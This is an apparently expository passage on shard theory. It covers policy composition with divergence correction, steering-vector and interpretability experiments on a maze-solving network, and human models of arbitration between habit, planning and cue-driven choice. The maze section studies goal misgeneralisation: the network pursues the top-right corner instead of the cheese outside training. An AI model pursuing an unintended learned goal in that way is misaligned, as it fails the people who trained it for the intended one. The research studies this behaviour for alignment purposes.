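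The first experiment used a simulated arm that pushed a cylinder across a table. One policy learned to push it to a vertical line and another to a horizontal line. Averaging their Q-functions gave a combined policy, which was tested on pushing the cylinder to the point where the lines crossed. For three such points, the combined policies missed by 0.11, 0.09 and 0.15 on average, on a scale where neighbouring vertical lines were 1 apart. Policies trained directly on each point missed by 0.11, 0.12 and 0.18. Deterministic policies, to which the bound does not apply, combined about as well, missing by 0.19, 0.12 and 0.09, so high entropy was apparently not essential in a task this simple.

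Haarnoja and colleagues then trained a real robot arm to stack Lego blocks and, separately, to avoid an obstacle, and tried each policy ten times with the obstacle in place. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked the blocks in 30% of attempts. The avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks every time. The avoidance policy had also learned to move toward the target block, so the two policies conflicted little once the arm was clear of the obstacle.

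### Correcting for later disagreement

Haarnoja and colleagues asked whether a correction could remove the bias in the average. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* derives one that is exact. For a reward b·r₁ + (1 − b)·r₂, with b between 0 and 1,

Q*(s,a) = b·Q₁(s,a) + (1 − b)·Q₂(s,a) − C_b(s,a)

C_b(s,a) = −τγ E[ln Σ_a′ π₁(a′|s′)^b · π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) · exp(−C_b(s′,a′)/τ)]

The proof replaces each Q_i in the combined agent's soft value with V_i + τ ln π_i. The soft value then splits into a weighted average of V₁ and V₂ and the logarithm of a sum over the product of the two policies. The separate Q-functions already contain the average, so the correction is the logarithm. Without discounting or chance, exp(−C_b/τ) is exactly the future normaliser. In the example, C_b is 0.51 for left and 0 for right, so the corrected agent goes right with probability 0.625, the same as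 under the path rule with gates of one half. When outcomes are random, the formula averages the logarithm over them, so the agent does not treat lucky outcomes as ones it can choose.

The result requires that each policy is optimal for its own reward and that both use the same temperature and act in the same environment. The weight b must also stay fixed. If the shards' gates change from g_i(s) to g_i(s′), the values V_i(s′) no longer cancel, and each shard adds an extra term proportional to the change in its gate. The theorem extends to more than two policies, but the correction becomes harder to learn, and *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* suggests that generalized policy improvement may be more practical for many policies.

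The same work compares the methods on tasks it calls "tricky". Each of the two shards has a private reward of 1 that is worth nothing to the other, and a third location gives both shards 0.75. With equal weights, the combined value is 0.5 for a private reward and 0.75 for the shared one, but each shard alone prefers its private reward. In an 8-by-8 grid, the private rewards lie in one corner and the shared rewards in another. The shards agree for much of the way toward the private corner and conflict only once the agent arrives, so a rule based only on the next step leads the agent there.

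| Task | Averaged values | Generalized policy improvement | Divergence correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, goals to the left and right | Fails to commit | Good | Good |
| Grid, goals to the left and up | Good | Often misses the chance to reach both | Good |
| Grid, tricky | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Moving point, tricky | Poor | Misses the shared reward | Good |
| Simulated arm with five joints, tricky | Mostly private rewards | Mostly private rewards | Mostly the shared reward |
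| Four-legged "ant", tricky | Poor | Good | Good |
| Ant, incompatible goals | Ends up between the goals | Good | Good |

Averaging the values fails when the shards conflict later, and the agent that compares policies fails when the best behaviour resembles neither stored policy. The ant task is a partial exception because policy improvement also found the shared reward there, although its success in general depended noticeably on the temperature.

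A fourth method learned the values for every weighting directly. It did well with the moving point but failed to learn a good policy for the ant in the tricky task. It also has to observe both rewards during training, whereas the correction needs only the two policies. The results came from five training runs per task, except for a task with a jumping ball, which had three. Every method except averaging largely succeeded at that task.

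An agent whose gates can take any value may not need to learn the correction for every weighting. In one test, the correction was learned only for b = 1/2 and multiplied by 4b(1 − b) for other weights, a formula that is exact for Gaussian policies of equal variance if the correction doesn't depend on the action. This worked almost as well everywhere except with the moving point, and using the policy-improvement value as a lower limit fixed that case. A network could therefore perhaps store roughly where its shards will clash, without storing a plan for every combination of gates.

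### Shards that foresee and bargain

The path rule takes later disagreement into account, but it does not protect any particular shard. One overview of shard theory describes someone who turns down the top-ranked law school because corporate law would strengthen an egoistic streak they dislike in themselves. If law school silenced their kindness shard, no disagreement would remain, and the path rule would give them no reason to stay away.

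Suppose law school is worth 3 to an ambition shard and −2 to the kindness shard, while another school is worth 1 and 1.5. Both shards are fully active now and would stay so at the other school, but law school would turn the kindness shard off. The other school wins by 2.5 to 1 under the present gates, but law school wins by 3 to 2.5 if each school is scored with the gates the person would have there. The motivated agents of Shuvaev and colleagues count later rewards at their later weights, so they would choose law school. To refuse it, an agent must predict its later actions from its later gates but judge the results by its present ones. None of the models so far does both. An agent that did would be playing a kind of game against its later self, choosing each action based on how it expected that self to respond.

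Bargaining would also require specifying what happens if the shards reach no deal. The forum page *Shard Theory* suggests that negotiation between sophisticated shards might explain why moral reflection changes people's values. One rule from game theory, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the outcome with the largest product of gains over what each party would get without a deal. In the earlier example, one shard values dinner, desk and coffee at 10, 0 and 8, and the work shard values them at 0, 10 and 8. If no deal means a coin toss between dinner and the desk, each shard expects 5 and gains 3 from coffee, so both accept it. If no deal means that the work shard decides, it can get 10 from the desk, so it refuses coffee at 8.

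One advantage of this rule over summing is that the shards need no common unit, because multiplying one shard's values by ten doesn't change the outcome. But the rule needs a fallback and a mechanism that holds a shard to an agreement after the situation has changed and the other shard is no longer active, and shard theory specifies neither.

The behaviour that motivates these ideas is weak evidence for them. Critics of the overview pointed out that any agent that protects its current goals, whether a coalition of shards or a single optimiser, would avoid a law school or a drug such as heroin if it expected the experience to change those goals. Another reader doubted that sophisticated game theory happens between shards in the brain, but thought the claim was at least testable.

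## Testing additive influences in a maze-solving network

Changing a network's internals can distinguish between descriptions of its shards that fit its ordinary choices equally well. Shard theorists tried this on a network that steers a mouse through mazes toward cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it to study goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations that differ from its training. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside the network for the goals it had learned and tried to strengthen or weaken them. Turner supervised the work, parts of which had already appeared in an online post with the same title by Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues (2023).

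### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, in which each value depends only on a small patch of the previous layer. It receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions: moving up, right, down or left, or doing nothing. It trained on 100,000 generated mazes for 200 million steps. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode.

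In every training maze, the mouse started at the bottom left and the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, so going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner took nearly the same path. When the cheese can be anywhere, the paths can differ, and the mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner instead in others.

The network has no memory, so its next action depends only on the current image. This rules out the earlier mixture model in which an agent draws a shard at the start of an episode and keeps it, because the network cannot store the draw. A mixture model would have to draw a shard again at every step, with weights computed from the image.

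The team asked readers to forecast its results before publishing them. One respondent gave a 70% chance that the team would find at least two sub-policies, one roughly pursuing cheese and the other the corner, a 60% chance of several context-dependent goals, and a 10% chance of a single objective that the network plans for. The results fit these forecasts well, but the team had named the two goals in its question. Turner's prediction was riskier. Before the project began, he proposed testing whether the straight-line distance to the cheese affects the mouse's choice even after accounting for the number of steps. An agent that only discounts later rewards should care only about steps.

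The two goals also don't explain all of the mouse's behavior. In one maze, it settles well below the top-right area and reaches neither target. The team at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. The earlier post concludes that the agent probably has some kind of corner goal, but its goals are richer than "get cheese" and "go to the top right".

### What predicts the choice at a fork

The mazes have no loops, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares. Mini and colleagues use the term "decision square" for the square where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner. They ran the network once in each of 10,000 mazes and discarded the mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the area where it was placed during training, which left 5,239 runs. They then used logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of measurements,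 to predict whether the mouse reached the cheese.

The regression on three distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes. Always guessing "reaches the cheese" was correct in 71.4%, so the regression made a little over a third fewer errors.

| Distance | Weight | Accuracy without it | Sign in 13 networks with different training areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% | Negative in all |
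| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −0.577 | 81.9% | Negative in all |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% | Negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |

Whether the mouse goes for the cheese depends most on the distance between the cheese and the corner. In one maze the mouse takes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and in another it does not take a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner. In shard terms, the cheese shard is more active in situations that resemble those where it was reinforced.

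A regression on choices between two paths can't by itself show that the cheese shard's influence weakens with distance from the cheese. It estimates only the difference between the cheese and corner influences, so the same weights would fit a corner shard that grows stronger when the cheese is far away. Attributing the effect to the cheese shard assumes that the corner shard doesn't respond to the cheese's location.

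Gates may not be necessary either. The team described an agent with fixed goals that would show the same main effect. It gets some value each turn for being near the corner and a constant value for reaching the cheese, but doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would lose more value by going to cheese far from the corner, because it would spend more turns away from the corner. The team doubted that this model would survive detailed testing but did not test it. Only the effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is clear evidence against it, since that distance shouldn't matter to an agent that has to go around walls.

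That distance has the weakest support of the three. Its correlation with the number of steps to the cheese is 0.886, and a reader of the earlier post warned that regression weights on correlated inputs can mislead, even in their sign. The warning was partly right, since the original analysis included a fourth distance with a puzzling positive weight, which the team later dropped as a statistical artefact. To check the other three, the team refitted the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only those three, of six candidate distances, had weights that never changed sign. Mini and colleagues also report no sign changes for the three in a further check on 200 random subsets of the distances, although a comment from the team under the earlier post mentions a few for the distance from cheese to corner.

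In a second batch of 10,000 runs, however, dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese did not reduce accuracy. In edited mazes, lengthening the path to the cheese while holding the straight-line distances fixed makes the mouse much less likely to take it, so the number of steps does matter. Edits that change only the straight-line distance are harder to make and gave mixed results. Turner's prediction may well be correct, but the evidence for it is considerably weaker than the evidence that context affects the choice.

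Another reader suspected that the split goals came from narrow training and predicted that training with cheese in more varied positions would produce an agent that almost always finds it. Turner replied that a network trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 area still sometimes goes to the corner.

### Channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, its internal state consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels and found eleven whose positive values move when the cheese moves.

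They then tested whether these channels affect behaviour by encoding the cheese's position. They ran the network on one maze, replaced the eleven channels' values with those from a different maze, and ran the remaining layers. If only the cheese's position mattered, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, these values changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% for values from a maze with the cheese in a different place. So the channels mostly encode the cheese's position but also carry some other information.

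Averaged over every square of 30 mazes, the contrast was smaller. Action probabilities changed by 0.88% with values from a maze with the cheese in the same place and by 1.26% with values from a random maze. For eleven randomly chosen other channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%, respectively. Turner found this contrast weaker than he would have expected. The average may hide large changes at a few forks because it includes many squares where the cheese hardly matters.

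Setting a single value in channel 55 to 5.5 often makes the mouse go to the corresponding place in the maze, as though cheese were there. Cheese itself normally produces values of about 0.6 in that channel. Mini and colleagues scored this by the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path from the start to the target. On 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 with channel 55 alone and 0.695 with a value of 1.0 set in all eleven channels. If every step had those probabilities, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a detour or pause 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second. Targets far from the path between the start and the corner were harder to reach.

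Putting real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese. The eleven channels also differ from one another. Editing channel 42, for example, has an effect only in certain parts of the maze. Grietzer described the channels as perceptual gates, each of which starts a slightly different cheese-seeking computation under slightly different conditions. The additive model's single cheese shard with one gate may therefore be a sum of smaller influences.

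### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

A steering vector is the difference between a network's internal activations in two situations. Researchers later add it to the activations of a whole layer to change the network's behaviour. If h is the state of the halfway layer, v the vector and α a chosen strength, the edit replaces h with h + αv, and the later layers run as usual.

The team computed the cheese vector by running the network on a maze with and without the cheese, keeping the mouse on its starting square both times, and subtracting the no-cheese activations from the cheese activations. Subtracting this vector while the mouse is on the starting square gives exactly the no-cheese activations, so that result is trivial. The test is to subtract the same vector when the mouse is anywhere else in the maze, where the match is not guaranteed.

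Across 100 mazes, the median probability of taking the cheese path at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Random vectors with entries of similar size made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the result depends on the direction in which the network is disturbed.

Grietzer observed that the mouse heads for the corner more strongly when it can get closer to the true top right. Turner used this to make the top-right vector. He edited a maze to open a path to a higher square, ran the network on the edited and original mazes, and subtracted the original's activations from the edited maze's. Turner noted that an isolated empty square in the corner was not enough, because the mouse had to be able to reach it. Adding the vector draws the mouse to the corner, even in mazes where it would normally stop short.

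The main text of Mini and colleagues' paper gives a formula for the top-right vector that reverses the order of subtraction and removes the cheese from the edited maze. Taken literally, the formula equals the cheese vector minus the top-right vector. The paper's appendix gives the order described here, and Turner's account leaves the cheese in place in both mazes. The difference affects any test of whether the two interventions are independent, because a top-right vector that included the removal of cheese would already contain the cheese intervention.

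Both vectors carry over to new mazes to some extent. The cheese vector works in another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of where it was in the original maze. The top-right vector from one maze often works in others, though in one case it made the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. The cheese vector also worked in the other networks that ever go out of their way for cheese, though the result was somewhat ambiguous for the network trained on a 2-by-2 area.

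### Measuring whether the effects add

The evidence for additivity comes from subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector at the same time. In the maze that Mini and colleagues show, the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the far corner. They report in an appendix that applying both vectors combines their "qualitative effects", though they claim in the heading only that the vectors "sometimes" do not interfere. Turner described the effects as "roughly additive".

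Checking this requires the probabilities from four conditions in the same maze and on the same square: no edit, the cheese edit alone, the top-right edit alone, and both. Let ℓ be the log-odds of the cheese path over the corner path in each condition. The interaction contrast is then

I = ℓ(both) − ℓ(cheese edit) − ℓ(top-right edit) + ℓ(neither)

The additive model predicts I = 0 if each edit affects only its own shard. The published results aren't enough to calculate I, because they show the combined edits only in pictures of one maze, with an arrow on each square for the mouse's likely direction.

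Such pictures could look the same under quite different models. Suppose that the mouse takes either the cheese path or the corner path, that its probability of taking the cheese path starts at the median of 0.81, and that the top-right vector alone would lower this probability to 0.40 (an invented number). In a mixture, the cheese edit might reduce the cheese shard's weight to zero, leaving a corner shard that takes the cheese path 3% of the time. The top-right vector would then have no weight left to shift away from the cheese shard.

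| Condition | Probability of cheese path, additive model | Probability of cheese path, mixture |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Cheese vector subtracted | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Top-right vector added | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both edits | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | +1.9 |

In the additive model, the two edits shift the log-odds by −4.9 and −1.9, from 1.45 to −5.3. In the mixture, the log-odds stay at −3.5. The difference is easy to see in log-odds, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.005 and 0.03, are too close for a reader to tell apart by the length of an arrow.

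Some mixtures would also produce a contrast of zero at a fork. Suppose a mixture's weights come from a softmax over shard strengths, as in Chan's toy example, and each shard always takes its own path. The log-odds between the paths then equal the difference between the strengths. If each edit changes one strength, the edits' effects on the log-odds add exactly as they would in the additive model.

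The contrast could also be nonzero even if the shards' contributions add at the outputs. The network has 15 outputs for its five actions. Two of the moves have three outputs each, the other two have one each, and doing nothing has seven. An action's probability is the sum of its outputs' probabilities, and the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. If a move's three outputs all start at 0, raising one of them by 2 raises the move's log-odds over a single-output move by 1.14. If two shards each raise a different output by 2, the log-odds rise by 1.66 instead of 2.28. If both raise the same output by 2, the log-odds rise by 2.94. A careful test would therefore cover the 15 outputs as well as the five actions.

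Where the vectors are added matters even more. The edit adds them to the halfway layer, so the next layer receives h − v₁ + v₂ by construction. Whether their effects on the logits are additive depends on the later layers, which contain many rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit's input is 1, one edit lowers it by 2 and the other raises it by 2. The unit outputs 1 with no edit, 0 with the first, 3 with the second and 1 with both. The separate effects are −1 and +2, which sum to +1, but the joint effect is 0. This interaction doesn't arise if the edits act on different units.

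Small contrasts in many mazes would thus be a discovery, because they would show that the later layers handle the two signals nearly independently. Large contrasts would be harder to interpret, because the top-right vector might change the cheese shard's gate as it passes through those layers. A commenter on Turner's post proposed a nearly identical test, which would apply the vectors at many strengths s and t and check whether the joint change in the later layers' output equals the sum of the changes from s alone and t alone. The post and its discussion report no results from this test.

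### Why the opposite edits do nothing

If a vector's effect on the logits were proportional to its strength, reversing its sign would reverse its effect. Adding the cheese vector should then make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector should make it avoid the corner. Mini and colleagues found neither effect. Adding the cheese vector left the probability of the cheese path essentially unchanged across the 100 mazes.

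Subtraction moved the median log-odds of the cheese path over everything else from 1.45 to −3.48, a drop of 4.9. An equal rise would have taken the log-odds to about 6.4 and the median probability from 0.81 to 0.998, a noticeable change. So the flattening of probabilities near 1 doesn't explain the missing effect.

A saturated gate could explain the asymmetry. If the visible cheese already opens the gate fully, adding more of that signal can't open it further, while removing the signal closes it. For the corner, the gate would already be closed in ordinary mazes, so subtracting could not close it further. One commenter on Turner's post compared this to a ReLU, whose output, once zero, stays there however much is subtracted. The additive model allows gates with such limits, so the failed edits are evidence only against a version in which the gate is proportional to the signal.

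But the regression limits where this saturation can occur. The mouse seeks cheese less when the cheese is far away, and it misses the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes with a fork. If distance acts through the cheese gate, that gate is often only partly open, and a stronger signal should open it more. The saturation would then have to occur before distance takes effect, for instance where the network registers the cheese's location. The strong response to a value of 5.5 in channel 55 doesn't contradict this, because that edit adds a signal where there was none and uses one channel in place of eleven.

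Two other observations don't fit a simple limit. In the network trained on a 6-by-6 area, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in the one maze Turner mentions. Strengthening the top-right vector sometimes increased its effect and sometimes didn't, and at high strengths the mouse's moves became incoherent. If a gate had fixed lower and upper limits, the effect would level off instead.

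### Perception or motivation

Grietzer suggested that the cheese vector changes what the network sees. Subtracting it would signal "no cheese here", and adding it would signal "there is definitely cheese here", which adds no information when the network already sees the cheese. This would explain why adding the vector did not work, and why the vector transfers only between mazes with cheese in nearly the same place. In several mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave just as it did with the cheese removed from the image. In at least one maze the behavior differed, so Mini and colleagues treat "hides the cheese" as an important approximation but not a full explanation.

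For the top-right vector, a commenter imagined an agent that values cheese as well as going up and right. The vector comes from comparing a maze that has a path to the far corner with one that doesn't, so adding it might make the agent act as though the path existed, while subtracting it would do nothing if there were no path to remove. Another commenter doubted this, because a network that turns the path into a general attraction to the corner should still respond when an edit lowers that attraction. That commenter expected the difference between adding and subtracting to shrink at later layers, where the signal might be closer to an attraction than to a path.

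Evidence from other layers is mostly missing. If subtraction simply hides the cheese from the network, it should work at any earlier layer, and perfectly on the image itself, where it just erases the cheese. Turner recalled, without having checked recently, that only the chosen layer gave good results, which counts somewhat against this reading.

In a comment on the earlier post, a reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation when it might only encode where the agent believes the cheese is. Turner answered that a motivation to seek cheese is just the part of the network that attracts the mouse to a target that normally moves with the cheese, and that the channel belongs to this part. He argued that any motivation consists of pieces that are not motivations. The reader accepted this but did not expect edited beliefs to control a more capable agent reliably, because such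 an agent makes complicated plans and the same false belief could lead it to do many different things.

In the formal models, edits can change different parts of the formula. A vector that hides the cheese changes the situation s, which may affect every shard that takes account of cheese. A vector that acts on one shard's gate changes only g_i, and only this kind of edit would separate a shard from its inputs. If the perception reading is right, a researcher could run the four-condition test without steering vectors, using edited images with the cheese present or absent and the corner open or blocked. This would avoid internal states that no image produces, but it would test whether two features of a maze have independent effects, which is a weaker claim than the independence of two shards.

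### Fitting the models against each other

Follow-up posts on maze agents appeared in 2023 and 2024, but no published study appears to have fitted the additive and mixture models to this network and compared them. Mini and colleagues released their code and data, and the network gives exact probabilities for every square, so a researcher could compare the models without estimating those probabilities from repeated runs.

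The comparison would have to tie the shards to goals, because unconstrained gates can reproduce any policy. A researcher could fit a cheese shard and a corner shard on some mazes, with gates or mixture weights that depend on the three distances, and test which model better predicts the network's choices on other mazes. The comparison should also include a single value function like the one the team described, with fixed goals and discounting, since the regression doesn't rule it out.

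The squares before the fork, where both paths run together, are a better place to test for addition than the fork itself. At the fork, the two shards favor different actions, and a mixture can look like addition. Suppose each shard alone would make the mouse nine times as likely to go on as to turn back, a probability of 0.90 if those are its only options. With both gates at 1 and no baseline preference, the additive model gives a 0.988 probability of going on, while a mixture still gives 0.90.

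Hiding the cheese would isolate the corner influence. The comparison also requires measuring the cheese influence alone, which the published edits do not allow because subtracting the top-right vector fails to weaken the pull of the corner. Without that measurement, a rise from 0.90 to 0.988 when the cheese appears could mean that the two influences add, or that the cheese shard takes control and is the more decisive of the two.

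## Whether influences add or take turns in human choice

Because nobody can edit a person's internal activations as precisely as Mini and colleagues edited the maze network's, psychologists set tasks in which two influences favor different actions and compare how well rival formulas fit people's choices. Most of these formulas apply a softmax to a weighted sum of scores, as the additive model does, but they differ in what determines the weights. A weight may stay constant, depend only on the current cue, or depend on how well each influence has performed, in which case one influence can gain control because another loses it.

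### Acting when a cue promises money

Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, asked 47 people to learn by trial and error what to do after each of four abstract pictures. For two pictures, the right response was to press a button when a circle appeared, and for the other two it was not to press. One picture of each pair came with a chance to win £1, and the other with a risk of losing £1. The right response won the money or avoided the loss 80% of the time, and the wrong response did so 20%. Each picture appeared on 60 trials.

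Learning from outcomes favours whichever response works. A second, "Pavlovian" influence prompts people to act when a reward is promised and holds them back when a loss is threatened, whether or not this helps. In an experiment with 47 people, each of four pictures called for a different combination of response and outcome. The two influences agreed when people had to press to win or hold still to avoid a loss, and conflicted when they had to press to avoid a loss or hold still to win. People did clearly better when the influences agreed, and only 26 met the researchers' standard for learning all four pictures.

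The model that fitted best gives each response a score:

W(s, press) = Q(s, press) + b + k · V(s)

W(s, hold) = Q(s, hold)

Q is the learned value of a response, b is a constant inclination to press, and V(s) is the learned value of the picture, regardless of which response the person made. The weight k can't be negative. After each trial, Q and V both move toward ρr, where r is 1, 0 or −1 and ρ is how much an outcome matters to that person. In shard terms, b belongs to the baseline, and the cue shard's influence depends only on the picture.

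We can illustrate the formula with the invented values ρ = 5, b = 0.5 and k = 0.25, assuming that the learned values have settled at those of someone who nearly always responds correctly.

| Picture | Learned value | Constant | Cue | Log-odds of pressing | Probability correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press to win | +3 | +0.5 | +1 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| Press to avoid a loss | +3 | +0.5 | −0.25 | 3.25 | 0.96 |
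| Hold to win | −3 | +0.5 | +1 | −1.5 | 0.82 |
| Hold to avoid a loss | −3 | +0.5 | −0.25 | −2.75 | 0.94 |

The cue's pull is stronger when the person can win than when they can lose, because a person who responds correctly wins on 80% of the trials where a win is possible and loses on 20% of the trials where a loss is possible. At the start, when the person is guessing, both rates are 50%, so the two pulls are equally strong.

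Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared six models using a score that penalises extra parameters. They started with learned values alone, then tried adding random errors, an initial or a constant inclination to press, separate sensitivities to reward and punishment, and the cue's value. The model that included the cue's value scored best, and it predicted the choices of 43 of the 47 people better than chance. Different sensitivities to wins and losses did not explain the pattern.

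None of the six models let the cue determine the choice on some trials and learning determine it on the rest, and one result seems to slightly favor such a mixture. People were about equally accurate on winning and losing trials, which means that a winning picture raised the rate of pressing by roughly the same amount whether pressing was right or wrong. If the cue controls a fixed share of trials, the two increases in probability are exactly equal. The additive model makes them equal in log-odds instead, and in the table above the probability of pressing rises by 0.03 where pressing is right and by 0.12 where it is wrong. The evidence is weak because the result averages over people at different stages of learning, but it is enough to show that the published comparison left out a serious alternative.

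### Planning and repeating

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) studied the conflict between planning and repeating choices that were rewarded. In their two-step task, a person chooses between two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. The person then chooses between two more symbols on that screen, each with its own slowly changing chance of paying money.

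Trials with a rare transition distinguish habit from planning. If someone chooses symbol A, lands unexpectedly on B's usual screen and wins, a habit strengthened by reward favours A, because choosing A preceded the win. A planner favours B, because B is more likely to lead back to the winning screen. Under habit, reward should therefore make people repeat their first choice after either kind of transition, whereas under planning a rare transition should reverse the effect of reward.

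The 17 participants, who each had 201 trials, showed both patterns. Reward made repetition more likely overall, and the effect depended on the type of transition. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that combines the two kinds of value before the softmax:

Q(a) = w · Q_plan(a) + (1 − w) · Q_habit(a)

The median weight was 0.39 on planned values and 0.61 on habitual ones. The combined model had a 92% probability of being the most common one in the population, but it best described only an estimated 48% of people, against 18% for the habit model alone. Some of the apparent combination could therefore come from pooling people who plan with people who act from habit, although 7 of the 17 people showed both effects individually.

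This w is a constant for each person, so the fit can't show whether context shifts control during the task. It also varies between groups. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of people with alcohol use disorder, found an average of 0.63 on the same scale of planning against habit. The study also simulated choices with known weights and recovered them fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82. That check assumes the formula is right, so it can't distinguish a weighted sum from alternatives.

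Daw and colleagues also scanned participants' brains and found that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers usually link to habit learning, reflected both kinds of value in proportions that matched each person's choices. This is evidence against a habit system that works independently of planning. The result fits well with adding the two values, but because the analysis pools many trials, a brain that alternated between them could produce a similar average.

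People also tended to repeat their first choice regardless of reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without values* (2019), explain such repetition with habits that grow stronger each time a person takes an action, whatever the outcome. If each repetition closes a tenth of the remaining gap to full strength, a new habit reaches 0.41 after 5 repetitions and 0.88 after 20. The habit therefore survives when the outcome loses its value, as when animals keep working for food they no longer want. A planner combined with this simple form of habit would explain the repetition and the effect of rare transitions in the two-step task, but not the overall effect of reward, so the data may reflect three influences. A habit that needs no reward would also fall outside Pope and Turner's definition of a shard, which requires reinforcement.

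### Weights that depend on experience

Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, proposed that people follow cues more when their actions seem to make no difference. Their formula is again a weighted sum:

V(s,a) = w · V_cue(s,a) + (1 − w) · V_learned(s,a)

V_cue is θ_s, the cue's average reward, for pressing and zero for holding still. V_learned is θ_sa, the average reward for that response to that cue. The weight w is the probability, given the evidence so far, that rewards don't depend on actions. The log-odds L of that hypothesis change by ln(θ_s/θ_sa) after a reward and by ln[(1 − θ_s)/(1 − θ_sa)] when no reward comes.

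Suppose a reward follows a cue 50% of the time on average, but 75% of the time when the person presses. A reward after pressing lowers L by 0.41, and a missing reward raises it by 0.69, so L falls by about 0.13 per press on average. Dorfman and Gershman start L at 0.5, which makes w = 0.62. Ten average presses lower w to 0.31. But if the person always presses, θ_s and θ_sa are the same (given the same starting expectations), so L doesn't change. A strong pull toward pressing can therefore keep a person from learning that the pull should be weaker.

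The researchers tested this in two online experiments, with 185 and 129 people after exclusions. Pressing was rewarded 75% of the time for one coloured square, holding still was rewarded 75% of the time for another, and a third square was a decoy. Pressing for the decoy was rewarded 50% of the time in the low-control condition and 80% in the high-control condition. The bias toward pressing, measured as the difference in accuracy between the other two squares, was larger under low control in both experiments. Those two squares had the same reward rates in both conditions, so something other than the squares changed their influence on pressing.

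The differences were small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations) and only just significant. The high-control decoy also gave rewards more often, so the overall rate of reward could explain part of the effect. A model whose weight followed the formula for L fitted much better than one with a constant weight, and the probability that it was the more common model was above 0.99 in both experiments. However, both models add values, so comparing them tests how the weight changes, not whether influences take turns.

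Later work supports the idea only in part. Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021), in *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, found that a rhythm in frontal brain activity tracked how much control people should have inferred, and that these inferences predicted cue-driven actions. In the unstimulated groups of a brain-stimulation experiment, *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making*, the fitted cue weight moved in the expected direction, but a bias score taken directly from choices was about the same under high and low control, so the support depends on trusting the model. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025) criticises the weight itself for fluctuating noticeably even when controllability stays constant. It proposes an alternative that follows how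 surprising recent outcomes have been, which is steadier but can't distinguish different kinds of uncertainty.

Another kind of arbitration compares how reliably each system predicts. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty proposed it in 2014 for planning and habit, and *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* sets out the steps:

1. The planner learns how likely each action is to lead to each situation, and the habit system learns the reward to expect from each action.
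2. Each system's recent prediction errors determine its reliability. The planner's error is 1 minus the probability it gave to the situation that occurred, and the habit system's error is the difference between the reward (including expected later reward) and its estimate.
3. The reliabilities set the weights on the two systems' values, and the person chooses by the combined values.

In the two-step task, a planner with the correct transition probabilities of 70% and 30% has an error of 0.3 after a common transition and 0.7 after a rare one, or 0.42 on average. If the probabilities were 90% and 10%, the average error would be 0.18, and the planner should gain influence even though the rewards and the symbols on the screen stayed the same.

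Task complexity matters as well as reliability. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, people planned more as the task became more complex, but fell back on habit when it was both complex and uncertain. People also differ in whether they arbitrate at all. *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* (2024) studied arbitration between learning from one's own outcomes and learning by watching others. On the whole, people favoured whichever source was more reliable at the time, and this tendency was strongest in people whose choices the arbitration model fitted best.

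In all these formulas, the weights are w and 1 − w, so raising one lowers the other. The cue term of Guitart-Masip and colleagues instead adds to learned value without lowering any other weight. A 2025 study of monkeys, *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, made the assumption of a trade-off testable. Its models combine a system that learns about stimuli with one that learns about actions. Some models use a fixed weight, and others update the weight by one of four measures of reliability. A more general version adjusts the baseline ratio of the two signals separately, so one signal can strengthen without an equal loss in the other.

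A weight that depends on past predictions can still be a gate g(s) if the situation s includes the person's memory. A more useful test is to make one system more reliable without changing the other system's cues. The other system's weight should stay the same if it is a gate that depends only on its own cues, and should fall if arbitration between the systems sets it.

### Telling a weighted sum from a mixture

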